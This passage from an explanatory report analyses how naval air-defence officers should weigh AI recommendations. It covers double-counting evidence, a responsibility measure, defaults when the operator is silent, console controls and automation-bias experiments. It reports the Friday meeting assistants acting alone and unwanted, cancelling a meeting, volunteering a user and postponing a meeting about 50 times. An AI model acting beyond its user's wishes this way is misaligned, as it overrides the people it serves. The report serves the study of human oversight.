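Multiplication is correct only if the new evidence is independent of the evidence behind the system's odds, given the aircraft's true identity. This means that among civil aircraft, finding one piece of evidence must not make the other more or less likely, and the same must be true among hostile aircraft.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of why it matters whether a person and an AI system reach their judgements independently. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. After two independent flags it is 83.1%, which is probably enough to start treatment. But if the doctor and the system have read the same X-ray in the same way, the second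 flag adds little information and the chance is still close to 6.5%.

The officer can err in either direction by counting evidence the system has already used. Suppose the system gives odds of 4 to 1 that an aircraft is hostile, after taking into account its steady climb on radar, which she judges four times as likely for an airliner as for a hostile aircraft. If she counts the climb again, she gets odds of 1 to 1 and holds fire, which raises her expected loss from 67.2 to 80. Or suppose the true odds are 2 to 1 and she counts a threatening course twice, at a factor of four. She gets odds of 8 to 1 and fires, at an expected loss of 106 instead of 67.

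Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out how much weight a person's evidence deserves when it partly repeats the system's. They treat each side's evidence as a collection of equally informative cues. They add the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, which is the same as multiplying the ratios, and each side's total gets a weight. The weights depend on how informative each side is and on the overlap, meaning the share of the system's cues that the person also has. Putting a system with eight cues and a person with four into their formula gives these weights:

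| Cues in common | Weight on the person's evidence | Weight on the system's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the system has all of the person's cues and four more, so a rational person gives her own evidence no weight. An officer whose doubt comes entirely from the track on her screen is in the same position.

People who ignore the overlap between their cues and the system's can do worse with advice than without it. By the same formula, a person who is right 84% of the time alone drops to about 83% if the system has only a third of her cues and she treats its advice as fresh evidence. The average loss is small because the cues she counts twice usually point to the right answer. Kong and colleagues also found that, when overlap is high, a more capable system can lower the accuracy of someone who double-counts, because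 it gives her more cues to count twice.

Their model includes a second error, giving advice too little weight, which can partly hide double-counting and protect people from its effects. When they fitted the model to data from 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-4o or a small Llama model, both now old, participants gave the system only a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. Help still raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. A course that taught officers to trust the software more without teaching them about overlap could therefore make their decisions worse. The data gave a much better estimate of trust than of awareness of overlap, so the fit is weak evidence on how often people double-count.

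Better evidence comes from an experiment with radiologists. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, whereas contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless people can correct these errors, it is usually best to give each case to either a person or the AI, not both. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on AI advice, also found that participants relied on their own first assessment although the AI is often more accurate. Neither study involved weapons or a countdown, but both suggest that an officer will tend to overvalue her own reading of the screen, which is where she adds least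 to the AI's assessment.

Reviewing the system's inputs can still help an operator recognise when it is likely to be wrong, even if they contain nothing the system lacks. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked 90 people to decide whether to land a probe on Mars, with an adviser that was right 60% of the time and failed in certain weather. Some participants first saw the satellite positions, weather and entry angle, which the adviser was also supposed to be using. They were less likely to end up agreeing with the adviser when it was wrong, but still did so in roughly 40% of those cases. The participants had no time limit, so the result may not carry over to a crew with 12 seconds.

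Two facts that are both new can also depend on each other. The message about the medical flight mentioned a faulty radio. Normally an unanswered call is about three times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a civilian one. But if this aircraft is civilian, it is probably the medical flight, which could not answer anyway, so its silence is almost no evidence either way. Before the message, the odds that the aircraft was hostile were 15 to 1. The message lowers them to 1.5 to 1, and they should stay there after an unanswered call. An officer who multiplied by three for the silence would reach about 4.7 to 1 and fire.

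### What the officer may know that the system does not

An operator's doubt about a recommendation is most useful when it is based on information the software never received. In combat systems, the missing information tends to fall into a few recurring types, and for each type there is something the operator can check.

| Information | Example | How she can tell whether the system used it |
|---|---|---|
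| Recent orders | A ceasefire began an hour ago | Compare the time of the order with the last update to the system's settings |
| Friendly movements | An allied helicopter left its ship early | See whether the flight appears on the display with its own identity |
| Known sensor faults | The radar has shown false dives all morning | See whether the system has marked the sensor as faulty or reduced its weight |
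| Local context | A medical flight left late from a nearby port | Ask whether the report came only by voice, or also through a data link |

How the operator learned a fact is often the best clue to whether the system's odds already include it. A fact she heard over the telephone two minutes ago is unlikely to be included, while anything she read on the combat display almost certainly is. If the software allows it, she can also enter the fact and see whether the odds change. If they do, she should use the new odds without adjusting them again for the same fact.

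Reports that arrive through separate channels may come from the same source. If the port tells the operator about a medical flight and an air traffic centre has sent the same flight plan to the ship's computer, the two reports count as one piece of evidence. Two colleagues who both repeat the port's message also count as one piece of evidence.

If a sensor is faulty, the officer has to remove evidence the system has already counted rather than add new evidence. Suppose the system's odds of 4 to 1 include a factor of eight for a sudden dive, and she knows that the radar's height readings are false. She should divide the odds by eight, which gives 0.5 to 1, and hold fire. She can do this only if the display shows how much each input contributed, because otherwise she can't tell how far wrong the odds are.

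Designers can make the boundary easier to see by keeping the system's inputs narrow. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, describes an agency that deliberately gave its algorithm only the history of a case and left the current concerns to its workers. That choice may have helped the workers and algorithm perform well together, although the experiment did not isolate its effect. A navy is unlikely to withhold a radar feed from its air defence software for this reason, but it could list on the console which feeds the software uses and when each last updated.

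Amin and colleagues distinguish between cues that an AI system could use and cues it has no access to, such as certain physical observations made on the spot. In their model, a more capable system uses more of the cues it can reach, while the share that the person already has stays about the same. New sensors or data sources change which cues the system can reach. If the navy links the medical flight schedule to the combat system, the likelihood ratio of the officer's message changes from 0.1 to about 1. Unless somebody tells her about the upgrade, she will keep overruling recommendations because of a fact the software has already taken into account.

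Sometimes everything the officer knows comes through the software. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that a person may formally authorise force after the system has already shaped how the decision is framed. An officer who sees only a fused picture, with no raw sensor data or other source, has no independent evidence to consider alongside the recommendation.

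### The Responsibility Quantification model

Engineers can estimate how much a person adds to a system's decisions. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a measure of this and applied it to a weapon that detects, classifies and engages targets but leaves the final choice to an operator.

The model uses signal detection theory, a standard way to describe how well someone tells targets from look-alikes. The person and the machine each observe some property of an object, such as its appearance or radar signature, and each observation gives a score. Targets score higher on average, but the two ranges overlap, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. With equal numbers of targets and look-alikes, and a threshold halfway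 between the averages, an observer is right 69% of the time with a *d′* of 1 and 84% of the time with a *d′* of 2.

The second ingredient is the threshold, the strength of evidence at which the observer decides to engage. The best threshold, expressed as a likelihood ratio, is:

threshold = odds against a target × (penalty for engaging wrongly ÷ penalty for holding back wrongly)

This is the officer's rule in another form. With two shots and odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a target, the ratio of penalties is 3.3, so she should fire unless her own evidence has a likelihood ratio below about 0.82 (3.3 ÷ 4).

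An operator with a machine's advice needs two thresholds for her own evidence, one for each label the machine can give. Douer and Meyer worked with an environment in which one object in five is a target and wrongly holding back is one and a half times as bad as wrongly engaging. Without a machine, an operator in this environment should engage when her evidence is at least 2.7 times more likely to come from a target than from a look-alike. If her sensitivity (*d′*) is 1 and the machine's is 2, the threshold drops to 0.26 when the machine labels the object a target, so she should engage unless her evidence is almost four times more likely to come from a look-alike. The threshold rises to 8.1 when the machine labels the object harmless.

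In 1,000 encounters, a rational operator would then behave as follows:

| Machine's label | Encounters | She engages | She holds fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 193 | 178 | 15 |
| Not a target | 807 | 7 | 800 |

The measure of responsibility asks how much of the variation in what she does remains unexplained once the machine's label is known:

responsibility = uncertainty about the outcome given the machine's label ÷ total uncertainty about the outcome

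Uncertainty here is Shannon entropy, which measures, in bits, how hard an outcome is to predict. Someone who knew only that the operator engages 185 times in 1,000 would face 0.69 bits of uncertainty about each encounter. Also knowing the machine's label would reduce that to about 0.135 bits. The score is the second figure divided by the first, or about 20%. A score of zero means that the machine's output fully determines the outcome, and 100% means that the outcome is independent of the machine.

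Douer and Meyer found that the score, which measures the person's share, depends mainly on the ratio of the machine's sensitivity to the person's. The score falls below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than double the person's, and is close to zero when it is more than triple. When the two are equally good, the score is 40% to 60% if both are accurate and 60% to 80% if both are poor, because the person has little reason to depart from their own view when the machine is poor.

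### Why a veto can carry almost no responsibility

In the model, the operator can reverse any recommendation, and no one overrides her. But her influence is small because she rarely has reason to disagree. In the example, she departs from the machine's label in 22 of 1,000 encounters. A system can therefore satisfy a rule that requires human approval while the machine determines nearly every outcome. Her sensitivity adds only a little. Even if she saw the machine's full score instead of a label, the best combined *d′* would be √(1² + 2²), or 2.24, compared with 2 for the machine alone.

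As with nominal human control, she may still take the blame for the outcome. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, calls an operator in this position a "liability sink". Douer and Meyer tested the model in a laboratory in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), and again concluded that a person's causal share is small when she works with a far better system, even if her formal role is a major one. This causal share is distinct from how responsible people feel.

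The operator's share rises when she values outcomes differently from the machine's designers. If the machine is three times as sensitive as she is, her share is under 10% when their thresholds are similar, but 40% to 50% when hers is more than ten times higher or lower. An officer who cares far more about civilian deaths than the designers did will rely less on the machine, even though it is the better detector, and may be right to do so.

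The measure has limits that matter for defence. It records how far the outcome varies independently of the machine, not whether the person improves it, so an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%. It leaves out time, so it gives consent control and veto control the same score, even though under veto control the machine acts if the operator freezes. It also assumes that she and the machine observe unrelated properties. If she were looking at the same radar data, her real share would be even lower.

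The score is also an average, so it can hide a rare but decisive fact. Suppose that once in 1,000 encounters an officer knows of a medical flight when the system's odds are 4 to 1. Overruling the system then lowers the expected loss by 188, but her share over all 1,000 encounters is close to zero. A designer should not remove her veto merely because her share is low. But the benefit averages only about 0.19 per encounter. If this was her only useful contribution, and the approval step delayed every launch enough to raise the average expected loss by more than that, the ship would be safer without the approval step.

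### Situations that are new to the system

Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, questions a common defence of the override, which is that combat keeps producing situations no training data could cover. He asks why one person under extreme time pressure would do better in a situation too novel for a model trained on extensive operational data.

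Santoro gives the example of a white van that intelligence has loosely linked to a threat. Soldiers judge such a van by its movements, its timing and any departure from local habits. He argues that engineers can in principle build those cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a soldier, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue. He proposes that commanders decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, and that operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of second-guessing single engagements.

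Much of this is sound. The officer's threshold of 3.3 to 1 comes from losses that a commander set in advance, and it would be a mistake for her to invent new ones with 20 seconds left. But the argument against overriding single decisions assumes, as Santoro says, that the operator has no more information than the system. In the case of the medical flight, the officer has information the system lacks because a message came by telephone. The situation is not too strange to interpret, and she can understand it without experience of similar cases.

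If a ship's system lacks the flight schedule, it does not help that engineers could "in principle" have included it. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) notes that simple formulas have often outperformed experts since at least the 1950s, but that there is reason to believe no learning algorithm, however sophisticated, can replace people who have information that is not in the data. The practical comparison is between the best system the ship can actually run and that system with the officer's knowledge added.

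Santoro's point about haste matters because a hurried officer may misremember. Suppose she never forgets a real medical flight but recalls one that does not exist in 5% of encounters without a flight. She is then only about 3.5 times as likely to recall a flight when the aircraft is civil as when it is hostile, instead of ten times. Her recollection still reduces the odds that the aircraft is hostile from 4 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, so she should hold fire. She would have to imagine flights in about 45% of encounters without one before her memory was too unreliable to justify overruling a recommendation at 4 to 1. At 49 to 1, even a perfect memory of the flight would not justify overruling it.

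The objection is strongest when she has no private fact, only a sense that the situation is unlike anything the designers planned for. She has little basis for a better estimate, but the system's figure is also suspect. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. Suppose that in such a setting the system's output carries no information, so the chance of a hostile aircraft goes back to the usual one in five. At odds of 4 to 1, she should hold fire if she thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that she is in such a setting. At 49 to 1, that chance would have to be more than about 27%.

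Those figures are low enough to be easily misused. Every engagement is new in some respect, and an officer who allowed a 6% doubt each time would never follow a recommendation at 4 to 1. With good test records, the odds should already have been lowered to allow for ordinary failures, so she would be counting those failures twice. She needs a specific reason for the extra doubt, such as an aircraft type missing from the training data or a classification that keeps changing without any manoeuvre. If the usual share of hostile aircraft is also unknown, as it may be on the first day of a war, she has no other number to use in the calculation. Her best option is then to follow a rule that the commander set beforehand for cases in which neither she nor the software can give a usable estimate.

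## What the system does while the operator has not answered

The radio call and the message about the medical flight help only if the officer answers before the decision window closes. She may be busy with another track, still reading, or cut off from her console. If she does not answer in time, the system takes its default action, which designers and commanders choose long before the encounter.

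The default matters in proportion to how often the operator misses the window:

expected loss = (share answered × loss when she answers) + (share unanswered × loss from the default action)

Suppose the aircraft is 80% likely to be hostile, and the officer misses the second-shot deadline at 99 seconds in 30% of encounters. In the other 70%, she waits for the radio call and uses it well, with an expected loss of 28.8. If the system fires by default, the expected loss is 67.2 in the unanswered encounters and 40.3 overall. If it holds fire by default, the expected loss is 80 in the unanswered encounters and 44.2 overall. If she missed the deadline in only 5% of encounters, the overall expected losses under the two defaults would differ by just 0.6.

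Consent control and veto control each build in one default. A designer has other options.

| Arrangement | If the operator does not answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consent control | Nothing happens | An attacker gets through while she is busy |
| Veto control | The system acts | Her distraction has the same effect as approval |
| Timed hold with a stated default | The system waits until a set moment, then does what the display has announced | Time may run out while she is still checking |
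| Handing over the question | A second person gets it | That person starts late and may lack authority |
| Buying time | The crew or system changes the situation so that the deadline moves | The change has its own cost and may gain little |

A timed hold differs from veto control because the system can either fire or hold fire when the hold ends, and this choice can vary with the target and the time left.

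Passing the question to a second officer works well if that officer's failures are unrelated to the first's. If the second officer would also miss the window 30% of the time, only 9% of encounters go unanswered. The expected loss falls to 32.3 with a firing default and 33.4 with a holding one, so the choice of default matters less. But a mass attack that overwhelms one officer probably overwhelms the next one too. The second officer also has less time to understand the case. If she misreads the result of the call one time in ten, the expected loss with a firing default rises to 34.2.

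She also needs the authority to decide. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding doctrine paper, says that an area air defence commander can delegate the authority to identify and engage targets, and recommends delegating it to the lowest practical level. It also warns that unplanned coordination between agencies inside the United States can delay a response. If the handover comes at 60 seconds and she must first ask for permission, she is unlikely to decide by 99 seconds.

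When there is plenty of time, referring an unanswered question to a higher authority can be enough. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo that US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 takes this approach to requests for counter-drone equipment. If an approval authority has not responded after 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's front office. A missing response therefore neither approves nor denies the request. The memo covers permission to field equipment and does not change the rules for using it.

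### Choosing between firing and holding

At an 80% chance that the aircraft is hostile, firing is the better default. If the chance is only 60%, the same default is disastrous. These are the expected losses when nobody answers:

| Chance that the aircraft is hostile | When the default takes effect | Fire | Hold fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99 seconds, two shots left | 67.2 | 80 |
| 80% | 128 seconds, one shot left | 84 | 80 |
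| 60% | 99 seconds, two shots left | 125.4 | 60 |

Until the officer replies, the system has only its own evidence, so its default should be whatever action would be best if nobody were at the console. With two shots left, this means firing above 77% and holding fire below it.

The right default can also change as time passes. At 80%, the system should fire at 99 seconds if the officer has not answered. If the designers set the timer to 128 seconds to give the officer as long as possible, the default should be to hold fire, because only one shot is left by then. Designers who change a timer therefore need to check that the default still makes sense.

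Holding fire can be unsafe. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) tells designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. A commander may still prefer one fixed default for each type of target, because operators can remember it. A default that changes with the estimate fits the evidence better, but the operator must always be able to see which action the system will take if they do not answer.

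The calculation assumes that the officer is equally likely to miss the window whether the aircraft is an airliner or hostile. But conflicting evidence takes longer to read, and airliners that look hostile may produce more of it. Suppose she misses the window in 50% of encounters with airliners and 25% of encounters with hostile aircraft, which is still 30% overall. Her silence then lowers the odds that the aircraft is hostile from 4:1 to 2:1, and the system should hold fire. This reversal happens once she is about 1.2 times as likely to miss the window with an airliner as with a hostile aircraft. Engineers can check for this pattern in exercise records, where they know what each aircraft was.

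### Asking, delaying and acting in sequence

A system can revisit the choice between asking a person and acting alone. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) proposed a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence of steps that ends when a person or the system makes the decision. They developed it for Fridays, software assistants that managed meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California in 2000. The stakes were low, but the problem was similar: a Friday had less information than its user, the user might not answer, and other people were waiting.

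The first version of Friday, a software assistant, learned from examples when to leave a decision to its user, and then waited indefinitely for an answer. While it waited, colleagues sat in a meeting room with no word from the missing person. The team added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. One user's Friday reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give, and a third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

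A weapon that waits indefinitely for the operator's consent could miss the deadline for acting because nobody is tracking it. A fixed time limit helps only if the action the weapon takes when the limit expires is a good one. Repeated short delays can also use up the time available to act.

Scerri and colleagues describe strategies with three letters. H means handing the decision to a human, A means that the software decides, and D means a delaying action, which moves the deadline at some cost. HA is therefore a question followed by a default, and HDA adds a delay before the default. For HA, with the software taking over at time *T*, the expected utility is:

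EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*. Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human operator's decision and the software's, accounting for how often each is wrong and how bad the errors are. W(t) is the loss from waiting until *t*. The integral covers every moment at which the operator might reply, and the last term covers the case in which she does not.

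The warship calculation is a simple case. Waiting adds no loss before 99 seconds, so W is zero. The quality of a decision is the negative of its expected loss, which gives 0.7 × (−28.8) + 0.3 × (−67.2), or −40.3.

The software should take the decision back if the expected loss from waiting longer comes to exceed the advantage of the person's judgement over its own. If the loss from waiting rises at a steady rate and a reply is always equally likely in the next minute, this never happens after the software has asked, because the choice stays the same. The software should then leave the decision with the person indefinitely. A strike on a fixed installation can be close to this case. The warship case is very different because the value of waiting drops sharply at 99 seconds. If the officer has not answered by then, the system should fire unless it estimates at least a 36% chance that she will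 answer before 128 seconds, the same figure as for the slow air traffic centre.

Scerri and colleagues also tested randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 decision makers, in which one could always answer instantly but made the poorest decisions. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the best judge and wait. When it grew quickly, the best strategy was usually to ask, wait briefly and then act. Between these extremes, longer sequences of transfers often did better. The best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. The values for harm and response time were invented, so the 70% figure does not apply to weapons. The pattern does support the earlier division between consent control for unhurried decisions and pre-set action for the fastest.

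The research group used software that planned ahead for possible replies and delays. It managed nearly 700 meetings over seven months and never repeated the serious mistakes of the first version. The developers reported this themselves and were among the users, so the evidence is encouraging but not independent. They also assumed that a user who replied was right, which a weapons designer cannot do.

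### When buying time is worthwhile

A delaying action is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss from waiting by more than the loss it causes. This is possible only when the loss from waiting would otherwise rise fast enough. Calculations by Scerri and colleagues for three kinds of meeting show how small the benefit can be.

| Situation | Act at once | Ask, then act | Ask, delay, then act |
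|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Users at their desks replied in five minutes on average, while those away took an hour. Postponing the meeting helped slightly when users were at their desks and did harm when they were away. In the model behind these figures, a delay is most useful when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. Someone who is unlikely to answer will probably stay silent during the extra time, and someone who answers quickly doesn't need it.

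The warship can gain time in several ways, some much more effective than others. If the ship turns away at 15 metres a second when the recommendation appears, the second-shot deadline moves from 99 to about 108 seconds, ignoring the time it takes to turn. Against the faster missile, the same turn gains about half a second. Preparing the launcher early, so that a launch takes 1 second instead of 5, moves the second-shot deadline to about 109 seconds, but leaves the officer only 1 second to stop a launch.

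A warning postpones the deadline only if the pilot reacts. If the aircraft turns away, the operator may no longer need to decide, although an attacker could turn away and come back. Tracking the aircraft without firing provides new evidence but does not postpone the deadline, because the aircraft keeps approaching. It makes sense only while the deadline is still some way off.

Suppose the crew can take a delaying action at 99 seconds that keeps both shots available a little longer, and an officer who has not answered has a one-in-three chance of answering in that extra time. Firing at once has an expected loss of 67.2. With the delay, the expected loss falls to 28.8 in the third of cases where the officer answers, which lowers the average by 12.8. The delay is worthwhile if the action itself adds a loss of less than 12.8. If one shot were as good as two, the officer could take until 128 seconds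 to answer, and a delay at 99 seconds would gain nothing.

Turning the ship is a worse option because the turn has to begin as soon as the recommendation appears, so its disadvantages apply in every encounter, including the 70% in which the officer answers in time. Even if the extra 9 seconds let the officer answer in a third of the remaining encounters, the average gain would be only 3.8. If turning leaves a merchant vessel unprotected, the loss may be greater than that.

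Further delays often bring in fewer answers. For example, half of the officers who are silent at 99 seconds might be slow, while the other half have not seen the question or cannot reply. If each delay gives two-thirds of the remaining slow officers time to answer, the first gives a third of the original silent group time to answer and the second gives a ninth.

| Delay | Chance that she answers during it | Reduction in expected loss |
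|---|---|---|
| First | 33% | 12.8 |
| Second | 17% | 6.4 |
| Third | 7% | 2.6 |

If each delay carries a penalty of 8, the crew should delay once and then let the default take effect, because the longer the operator goes without answering, the less likely an answer becomes.

Scerri and colleagues give two other reasons for the declining benefit of successive delays. When the harm from waiting is accelerating, the first delay slows its growth and leaves less for the next to prevent. Each delay may also do more harm than the last, as when colleagues lose patience with a meeting that is postponed for the third time. But this decline does not always happen. Scerri and colleagues proved that for any number of delays, there is some combination of harms and response times for which that number is best.

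### What the calculation leaves out

Some legal duties apply regardless of expected loss. If the law or a commander's orders forbid firing at a certain kind of target without a person's approval, the system must hold fire even when firing would give a lower expected loss.

Designers can express such duties as limits on the system's calculation. The meeting software let users forbid particular actions, and some used this to stop its agent, Friday, from acting alone just before a meeting. The software then also ruled out any earlier step that could lead to a forbidden situation. A navy that forbids launches without approval should apply the same reasoning and check that its system requests approval early enough for someone to answer.

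Accountability for a default action is harder to settle. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a statement in which the United States told a United Nations expert group that an operator who reflexively approves recommended strikes exercises little judgement, and that automation can carry out human judgement. On that view, a commander who sets a default after considering the likely cases has made a real decision. But neither the commander nor the officer who ran out of time has considered this aircraft. The system's records should at least identify who set the default, for which conditions, and when, because investigators may otherwise treat the officer's silence as her decision.

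The other omission is an enemy who knows what the system does by default. If an attacker can jam the officer's console so that she always misses the window to answer, and the system does not recognise the jamming, the expected losses depend on when he jams it.

| When the officer misses the window | Fire by default | Hold fire by default |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time, whoever is in the aircraft | 40.3 | 44.2 |
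| In every attack, and 30% of the time with airliners | 37.8 | 92.6 |
| With every airliner, and 30% of the time in attacks | 69.7 | 31.6 |

An attacker who knows that the ship holds fire by default can block the officer's answer and then attack. If the ship fires by default, he can jam her console as an airliner passes and cause the ship to shoot it down. Keeping the default secret helps, but enemies can learn it by probing and watching the response. Varying it at random would make it harder to exploit, but the system would sometimes take the worse action by design, and the officer would be unsure what it will do. Making her answers harder to block, with a second console or a separate voice line, is better protection because the default then matters less.

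### The controls an operator needs

An operator can use these arrangements only if the console gives her a separate way to express each decision. The following options cover the main needs.

| Control or rule | What it does | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keeps the recommendation open for a stated time | She has to accept or discard a recommendation she is still checking |
| Reject | Cancels the proposed action but keeps tracking the target | A hold runs out and the system does what she had decided against |
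| Abort | Stops an action already under way | She cancels a proposal and believes that she has stopped a missile |
| Choice of scope | Applies the command to one target, a class of targets or the whole function | One doubtful track leads her to switch off the ship's defence |
| Visible countdown | Shows what will happen, and when | She mistakes a firing default for a holding one |
| Limit on holds | Caps the total delay | A series of short delays uses up the window |
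| New approval | Cancels consent when important facts change | The system fires on the basis of an outdated answer |
| Lost-link rule | Sets what happens when her commands cannot get through | The system treats a broken connection as consent |

The Department of Defense directive covers part of this list. It requires interfaces to show the system's status, make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Operators of supervised autonomous weapons must also be able to end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. The directive has no separate requirement for a control that postpones a decision, so a buyer who wants one has to specify it.

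The hold, reject and abort controls should be physically distinct because they have different effects. After a rejection, the system should repeat the proposal only if the evidence has changed by a set amount, and it should show what changed. The abort control should indicate whether an abort is still possible. If a missile in flight cannot accept the command, a lit abort button gives the officer false hope and may distract her from warning the aircraft.

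When an officer rejects a recommendation because of the medical flight, the rejection should by default affect only that track. She should be able to select a wider setting if she learns that several medical aircraft are using the same route and has no time to reject each recommendation separately. The wider setting should have an expiry time and stay visible on the display, or the next watch may not know that the system is ignoring part of the airspace.

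The countdown should show both of the ship's deadlines and the default attached to each. At 50 seconds, for example, it could show that the system will fire in 49 seconds unless the operator answers, and that a later launch would allow only one shot. If the countdown shows only numbers, she has to remember which default is in force.

A limit on the total length of holds works better than a limit on their number. The later version of Friday could postpone a meeting at most three times, which ended the run of five-minute delays. But the warship has only 89 seconds between the recommendation and the second-shot deadline, so three 30-second holds would run past the deadline. The system should let the officer divide the 89 seconds among holds as she likes. To hold any longer, she should have to confirm that she is giving up the second shot.

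Approval should lapse when a new fact could reverse the decision. Suppose the officer approves a launch after an aircraft ignores one call, when it is 93% likely to be hostile, and the aircraft then answers a second call before the missile leaves. The chance that it is hostile falls to about 48%, below the 77% needed to fire, so the system should stop and ask her again. A change of course that moves the estimate from 93% to 91% should not trigger a new question, because it doesn't change what she should do.

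If the estimate hovers around the threshold, the system may prompt the operator repeatedly. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) list several failures that can occur between an operator and an AI system, including a recommendation that changes frequently and one that takes too long to understand. Using an invented assistant for air traffic controllers as their example, they warn that controllers who repeatedly meet such failures may stop reading the advice or follow it without understanding it.

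One remedy that Larwood and colleagues discuss is hysteresis, which makes a system slower to change back than a single threshold would. The warship's software could start recommending a launch above 80% and withdraw the recommendation only below 74%. An estimate that wavered between 76% and 78% would then leave the display unchanged. However, the recommendation can be slightly wrong near the threshold. At 74%, the software could still recommend a launch even though firing has an expected loss about 11 higher than holding fire. They caution that hysteresis may not always be possible in more complex systems.

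### Losing the link during a hold

If the link between the officer and the system fails, the system cannot distinguish an officer who is still deciding from one whose commands are not arriving. A signal exchanged between the console and the weapon every second or so lets both detect the break. The officer also needs to know, since she may otherwise keep pressing a button that no longer does anything.

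When the link to the operator fails, the right response depends on what she did beforehand. If she had not answered at all, the system has only its own evidence to go on, and the ordinary default is a reasonable starting point. A commander may still choose a more restrictive default, because an attacker could have caused the failure.

If she had pressed hold, that is also evidence about the aircraft. If officers are three times as likely to press hold for a civil aircraft as for a hostile one, her hold lowers the odds that the aircraft is hostile from 4:1 to 1.3:1, and the system should hold fire. A system that launched when the timer ran out would fail to use the only information she had given. However, if crews press hold out of habit for every track, a hold is not evidence about the aircraft, and this reason for holding fire no longer applies.

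If the operator had already approved the launch, the system can complete it, but only against the same target and only while the facts behind her approval still hold. If those facts change and she cannot be reached, the system must end the engagement, because US policy requires a system outside its limits to either do that or seek operator input. A rejection should also remain in force while she is out of contact and afterwards, so an aircraft she rejected must not become a new target because the software restarted or gave its track a new number.

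These rules are hardest to apply to the fast missile, because the officer has only 12 seconds and a broken link may be part of the attack. If the system holds fire whenever contact fails, an attacker can disarm the ship by breaking the link, but a system that fires at anything fast may hit a friendly aircraft. A commander can set limits beforehand, allowing the system to launch without contact only against objects whose speed and height rule out any aircraft, within a set area and for a limited time. The system only tracks everything else until the link returns.

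## How operators behave under time pressure, and how the display changes it

If she had unlimited time, the officer could work out the odds that the aircraft is hostile and compare them with the threshold for firing, but with a minute left she depends much more on habit and on what the screen shows her first. Experiments have measured how often people in roughly similar positions follow bad advice or reject good advice, and some have compared different displays. Most participants were civilians, and none was in danger.

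### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Automation bias takes two forms. An operator makes an error of commission if she acts on a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission if she fails to act because the system raised no alert. By 2006, Cummings was warning about automation bias in time-critical military systems, but there is still little experimental research on military users.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

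Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five untimed practice rounds, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

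| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice, main text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed their answer after advice, summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Followed the algorithm when it was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The paper gives two sets of switching rates and does not reconcile them. In both, cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the public. The last row is more informative because it covers only cases in which the algorithm was wrong, and only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against what they saw. The paper also reports automation bias rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, but the totals behind them include trials with correct advice, in which nobody could make this error.

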